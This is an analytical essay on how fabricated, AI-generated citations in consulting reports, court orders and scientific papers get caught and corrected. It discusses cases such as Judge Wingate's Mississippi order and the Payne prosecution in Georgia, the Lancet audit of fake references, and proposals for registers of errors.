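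Some clients can insist on accuracy. In Australia, the department's final payment to Deloitte depended on the report meeting professional standards, so the department could have refused to pay until Deloitte corrected the references. Instead it paid and had to ask for the money back. Looking up 150 references at two minutes each would take about five hours, a small addition to a six-month review.

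Clients also have a reason to stay quiet about errors after a report is released, because an error embarrasses the official who accepted it. In Newfoundland, internal emails show that government staff had listed Deloitte among those who approved a draft press statement about the fake citations. The health department told Brake it had consulted Deloitte only about the timeline of the firm's review. Even by that account, the client was coordinating its public response with the firm whose work was in question, which an opposing lawyer would not do.

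### Reputation

Consulting firms depend on clients' trust, so public embarrassment may discipline them even without a regulator. EY and KPMG withdrew their reports within weeks of the criticism becoming public, and Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised in writing. Refunds alone are a weak incentive, so most of the motive to check would have to come from the risk to a firm's reputation. If outsiders exposed one faulty report in 100 and refunds matched Deloitte's in Australia, a firm would repay an average of about A$976 per faulty report. Checking 150 references would cost A$1,000 if an employee's time is worth A$200 an hour.

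It is hard to tell whether firms learn from having such errors exposed. Two faulty Deloitte reports came to light within three months, but the firm had finished the Canadian one before anyone exposed the Australian one, so they don't show that it failed to learn. The KPMG report is dated October 2025, the month in which Deloitte's refund made international headlines, but KPMG may have finished most of it before then.

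Reputation also works badly as a check when the buyer can't tell which part of a firm earned it. Ryan Stack, an accounting professor quoted by Brake, says that Deloitte's consulting business benefits from the reputation of its audit business. A client may trust the consultants because the regulated auditors are reliable, although different people do the work under different rules.

### A random sample of reports

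Researchers have already done something similar for science. The *Lancet* audit led by Maxim Topaz found fake references in about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers by February. Reviewers may stop other fakes before publication, but journals seem to catch very few afterward. Reports with no assigned checker may therefore do no worse than journals after publication, and the two Deloitte reports were at least corrected.

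A comparable study of consulting could use public procurement records, such as Australia's AusTender, to pick 400 published reports at random. The researchers would look up every academic reference, ask the authors about any they couldn't find, and count how many of the fake ones someone had already reported or corrected. GPTZero's findings can't substitute for this study, because GPTZero chose its reports with an automated search for suspicious ones.

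If 5% of the reports contained a fake, the sample would include about 20 such reports. That is enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points, but too few to measure the catch rate precisely. Even if nobody had reported any of the 20, the true catch rate after release could be as high as 14%. To compare consulting with law, researchers would need several thousand reports, or a way to pick out those that cite a lot of academic work. They would also have to examine a random sample of court filings in the same way.

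References to web pages, policy documents and other reports would be harder to check. Retraction Watch looked up 32 such references in the World Bank report and could not find or verify at least 14, but some of those documents may have moved. Consulting firms also often shorten their citations, so a checker may not be able to tell which document the author meant. The researchers should count these references separately, and read a few sources from each report to see whether they support the claims that cite them.

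The researchers would need drafts as well as published reports to measure private checking. A national audit office could ask for both, count the fake references removed before publication, and record who asked for the removals. A department could also, with the firm's agreement, put five invented references into a draft and see how many its staff found before release.

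## Correcting errors after others have relied on them

Correcting a document does not undo the decisions people made while they trusted it. Suppose a treatment guideline cites an invented trial. Even if a reader spots the fake within a week and the publisher removes the citation within a month, doctors who changed their prescriptions because of the trial will keep prescribing the same way unless somebody tells them. Different people are often responsible for finding an error, correcting the document and undoing the error's effects.

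Courts have particular trouble correcting their own errors. A judge who notices a fake case in a lawyer's brief can refuse to rely on it, but if the fake case is in the judge's own order, the parties have to ask that judge to admit the mistake or persuade a higher court to step in.

### The Mississippi restraining order

In June 2025 a group of teachers, professors, students and others sued to stop House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Jackson, issued a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law briefly while the court hears more argument.

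The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants nobody had sued, according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. It attributed four phrases to the law, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it. It also cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the court's records. Anyone with the law and the case file could have caught these errors without a legal database.

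The state's lawyers filed a motion on 22 July reporting errors in the order, and the plaintiffs did not oppose it. The next day Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, still dated 20 July, and removed the original from the public docket (the court's list of filings). But the replacement cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, an appeals court decision that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today questioned this citation the same month (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*).

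The state asked Wingate to put the original back on the docket, marked as superseded. He refused on 1 August and called the mistakes "clerical". Later that month, he found that the law conflicted with the First Amendment and granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case is pending (*Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025).

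Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate on 6 October to ask whether anyone had used AI. Grassley (2025) pointed out that in another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge had just made a lawyer explain non-existent citations under oath. He asked how Wingate distinguished those errors from his own "clerical" ones.

Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "as a foundational drafting assistant", and that an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review. By "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not a flaw in the legal reasoning. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and his staff attach a printed copy of every cited case.

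Printing the cases would have exposed *Cousins* as fake. But Wingate did not mention *Cousins* in his letter, and docketing a draft by mistake does not explain how the case got into the replacement. According to Grassley, the state objected in its motion to errors in the parties, quotations and declarations. Whoever prepared the replacement may have fixed only those errors.

Wingate said he removed the original order because he did not want anyone, including people without lawyers, to cite it. That risk is real, but Westlaw and Lexis handle it by keeping faulty decisions and adding a warning, which preserves evidence of the error. The appeals court could read the original order only because the state had attached a copy to a motion, and the judges wrote that they were "lucky" to have it.

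On 22 October 2026 that court, the Fifth Circuit, cancelled the injunction and ordered that the case go to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The court did not sanction the original judge. Appeals courts review decisions and leave complaints about a judge's conduct to a separate process, and only Congress can remove a federal judge. A lawyer who had filed the same text could have expected a fine or a disciplinary referral.

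The state reported the errors within two days and Wingate replaced the order within three, but the Fifth Circuit ruled 459 days after the original order. It is hard to tell how much the fabrications influenced the injunction. The ones Robinson describes were in the July order and its replacement, and the Fifth Circuit also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one appeals judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate.

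The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the law is constitutional. If it is, the state lost 15 months of enforcement. If it isn't, the plaintiffs have lost their protection partly because of mistakes that the judge's staff made and the plaintiffs never defended.

Another federal judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, dealt with a similar problem more simply, by withdrawing a ruling in a securities lawsuit after learning it contained errors. The Star's *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Withdrawing a whole ruling takes more of the parties' time, but it avoids issuing a corrected version that still contains fabricated material.

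### Orders drafted by lawyers

Fake cases can also enter a court's order through a draft written by one of the lawyers. In Georgia, Nimat Shahid asked a court to reopen her 2022 divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before notifying her only by publication. The court refused in an order that relied on two non-existent cases. According to *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had cited both cases in an earlier filing and appeared to have prepared the order.

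Shahid pointed out the fake cases when she appealed. Lynch did not address this, and 11 of the 15 cases in her own brief were invented or irrelevant. The appeals court ordered Lynch to pay Shahid $2,500, the most its rules allow, and sent the case back for a new hearing.

Shahid could easily have lost, because she needed the court's permission to appeal and had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without a transcript, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. The judges decided that two fake cases were enough to overcome that presumption. If the order had instead misdescribed two real cases, the error would have been less obvious and Shahid might have found it harder to win.

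Eleven days later, a judge in Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, issued a rule for lawyers and self-represented litigants. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Schwall, 2025) covers proposed orders as well as briefs, but applies only to that judge's cases.

In neighbouring Clayton County, Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to write her briefs and a draft order, and did not check the citations. The trial court denied Payne's request on 12 September 2025 in an order that Leslie had largely prepared.

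At the Georgia Supreme Court the following March, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that at least five of the citations were to "cases that don't exist", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Did a Clayton County prosecutor use artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. Leslie said she did not believe those citations had been in her draft. Nine days later she admitted that she had used AI, and identified 12 more cases in her trial-court briefs that did not support her arguments.

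In *Payne v. State*, the court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. It also vacated the order and told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had written (Land, 2026). That prevents fakes from entering the order through a lawyer's draft, but the trial judge has to do more of the writing. Two justices dissented from the part of the decision admonishing the district attorney's office, because the district attorney had already apologised and disciplined Leslie.

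The justices complained that the false citations had "sidetracked" them from deciding Payne's appeal. Nearly eight months after the faulty order, she was again waiting for the trial court to rule on her request for a new trial.

In *Campos v. Munoz*, the California dispute over visits to a pet dog, the appeals court recognised the error but let it stand because the appealing side's own lawyer had supplied the draft order. Yvonne Campos, a San Diego judge quoted in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026), said the court also reprimanded the trial judge for signing the order without checking it. She reads the decision as a warning that judges could face discipline for approving AI-generated work unchecked.

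### Errors that no appeal reaches

Even a careful appeals court can leave most errors in place, because appeals courts see a small and unusual part of what trial courts do. The losing side has to appeal, which can cost more than the dispute is worth. Somebody then has to notice that the order cites a fake case, and the court has to accept that the error matters. As an invented example, suppose trial courts issue 1,000 orders that cite a fake case. If the losers appeal 100 of them, somebody notices the fake case in 50 of those appeals, and the court lets 10 of the 50 orders stand for procedural reasons, appeals will undo 40 of the 1,000 orders, or 4%.

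Some orders are especially unlikely to reach an appeals court. A defendant who never responded to a lawsuit may not read the default judgment. Parties usually can't appeal federal temporary restraining orders, which normally expire after 14 days unless the judge extends them. The Fifth Circuit examined Wingate's order closely, mainly because he followed it with an injunction, which the state could appeal.

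Arbitration offers even less protection. The parties hire a private arbitrator to decide their dispute and usually give up the right to an ordinary appeal. A court can annul the arbitrator's award for a serious flaw such as an unfair procedure, but in most places it can't annul it just for a legal error. A Québec award that a court annulled in 2026 is one of the few known to involve AI errors. Most awards are confidential, so researchers can't search them for more examples.

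### The *Lancet* audit

No appeals court can order a scientific journal to retract a paper, which means telling readers not to rely on it.

In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) examined nearly 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They could check only references that had a PubMed number, about three-quarters of the total. For each one, their software fetched the record under that number and compared it with the title in the reference.

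A mismatch often had an innocent cause. One paper cited a real study as "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", shortening a much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out cases like this. The software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The researchers counted a reference as a mistake if its title turned up in any of them, and as a fabrication if it didn't.

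The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate of fabricated references rose faster, from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, because the affected papers also contained more of them on average.

Three reviewers checked 500 entries without knowing how the software had classified them, and estimated that 91% of the references it flagged as fake were fake. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 3,700 of the 4,046 flagged references are fake. The test did not measure how many fakes the software missed.

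The *Lancet* audit probably missed most fake references. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist would normally have no PubMed number, so the audit would have excluded it. The audit could include a fake only if the author or chatbot had supplied a number, or if a publisher's software had matched the reference to the wrong paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which searched by title, estimated that PubMed Central gained about 8,000 fake references in August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in more than three years. The two studies covered somewhat different sets of papers, but that can't explain such a large gap.

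The trend in fake references is more reliable than the total, if the share of fakes with a PubMed number stayed about the same. AI may not be the only cause of the rise. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the researchers also considered growth in paper mills and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes. In one surgical journal, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. Those papers contained 15 fake references in total.

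Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the researchers had left out considerable detail about their methods. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it did not separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from less important ones. He thinks inaccurate or biased references to real papers are a bigger problem. The audit checked only whether sources exist, so it could not detect these.

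By February 2026, publishers had acted on fewer than 2% of the 2,810 papers, or 56 at most. This is weak evidence of how publishers respond to complaints, because many of the papers may never have been reported to them and some were only a few weeks old. A fairer test would be to send each publisher a list of its papers from this group and count the corrections a year later.

### Retraction or correction

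In a commentary published with the audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In their view, people who put their names on a paper take responsibility for all of it, and retractions might make other authors check their references.

David Resnik, who works on research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how the paper uses the reference. Topaz agrees. He would retract a paper whose conclusions rest on fake references, and gave the example of one in which 18 of 30 references appear to be invented. He would publish a correction for a paper with one or two incidental fake references.

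The choice between these rules affects many papers, because 2,564 of the 2,810 had only one or two fake references. A blanket rule would also make false alarms more harmful. If each of those 2,564 papers had a single flagged reference and journals retracted them all without further checks, 91% precision would mean about 230 wrongful retractions.

An author who didn't open a source may not have checked the statistics either, so a fake reference is a reason to examine the rest of the paper more closely, as a court might do with a brief that contains a fake case. That concern is also part of the case for retracting every such paper. But if the data hold up, a retraction leads readers to distrust a sound result and punishes co-authors who had nothing to do with the references. The head of publication ethics at PLOS told Retraction Watch that the publisher does not automatically treat fake references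 as misconduct, since misconduct involves intent.

The case-by-case approach also has a weakness, because an editor usually decides whether a reference matters by asking the author, who has an incentive to say it doesn't. Deloitte and the US health department both said their conclusions still held without their fake sources. An editor could instead ask for a real source that supports the same claim, and require the author to delete the claim if there isn't one.

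Some journals already retract a flawed paper and replace it with a corrected version. *JAMA* can do this when an honest error runs through a whole paper, and it keeps the original available. The Georgia Supreme Court did something similar in *Payne* when it ordered the trial court to write a new decision, whichever way it ruled.

People who relied on a paper aren't automatically told when it is corrected or retracted. Suppose a paper cites an invented study to support the claim that a drug halves infections. A review repeats the claim and cites the paper, and a hospital guideline cites the review. The journal can fix the original reference, but the guideline still recommends the drug, and it doesn't mention the fake study. This is more worrying because the *Lancet* audit found 57% more fake references per paper in review articles than in other papers, and doctors often read reviews instead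 of the original studies.

Topaz and colleagues want indexing services to attach warnings to a paper's record so that they appear wherever the record does, somewhat as a citator attaches a signal to a court decision. A warning would alert the review's authors if they checked the record, but somebody would still have to work out which of the review's conclusions depended on the claim.

### Registers of errors

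Fields that depend on learning from failures often collect reports of them in one place. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send in their own mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally won't fine or suspend a pilot for an accidental violation that the pilot reported within 10 days, so pilots have a reason to report errors that nobody else noticed.

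Medical device manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The FDA publishes these reports but warns that they can't be used to calculate how often a device fails, because many failures go unreported and the number of uses is often unknown.

Law has no official list of AI errors, and the main one is privately run by Charlotin. In a letter to Grassley, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) wrote that it knew of AI incidents "anecdotally" but did not systematically track judges' responses to them nationally. It collects figures on sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy cases, where a statute requires it to.

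General AI registers include some of the court cases. The AI Incident Database covers the orders by Wingate and Neals, though it dates Wingate's replacement order to 22 July, a day earlier than Wingate did. The OECD's monitor covers the Payne case in *Georgia Prosecutor Disciplined for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2026), whose summary is labelled "AI generated". These short summaries help people find cases but add little to what the courts have already published.

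Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis and runs an AI company, wants Congress to extend the bankruptcy rule. In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), he proposes that the Administrative Office publish figures on all AI-related sanctions and fee awards in federal courts. The law would not restrict AI or govern when judges punish anyone. Roberts argues that the figures would show whether errors cluster in particular courts, and whether larger penalties or disclosure rules deter them.

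Official figures would include sanctions that Charlotin never hears about and would not depend on one person to keep counting. But a register of federal sanctions would leave out Wingate's orders, which led to no sanctions, and the two Georgia cases, which were in state courts. It would also leave out every case that ended with a warning. Like Charlotin's counts, the figures could not show on their own whether penalties deter errors.

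A register of errors would be more useful than a register of sanctions. Each entry could record which tool produced the error, who found it, how long that took and whether anyone had relied on it by then. If several firms found the same kind of false quotation in drafts from one research product, the product's developer could fix the problem. At present, each firm can correct its own draft without learning that other firms have found similar errors.

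Errors that lawyers catch before filing would be the hardest to collect, because a lawyer who reports one gains nothing and may worry about discipline or an angry client. Pilots report their errors to NASA partly because it has no power to punish them. A law school or an insurer could collect reports from lawyers, but courts and state bars would have to agree not to use the reports against the people who sent them.
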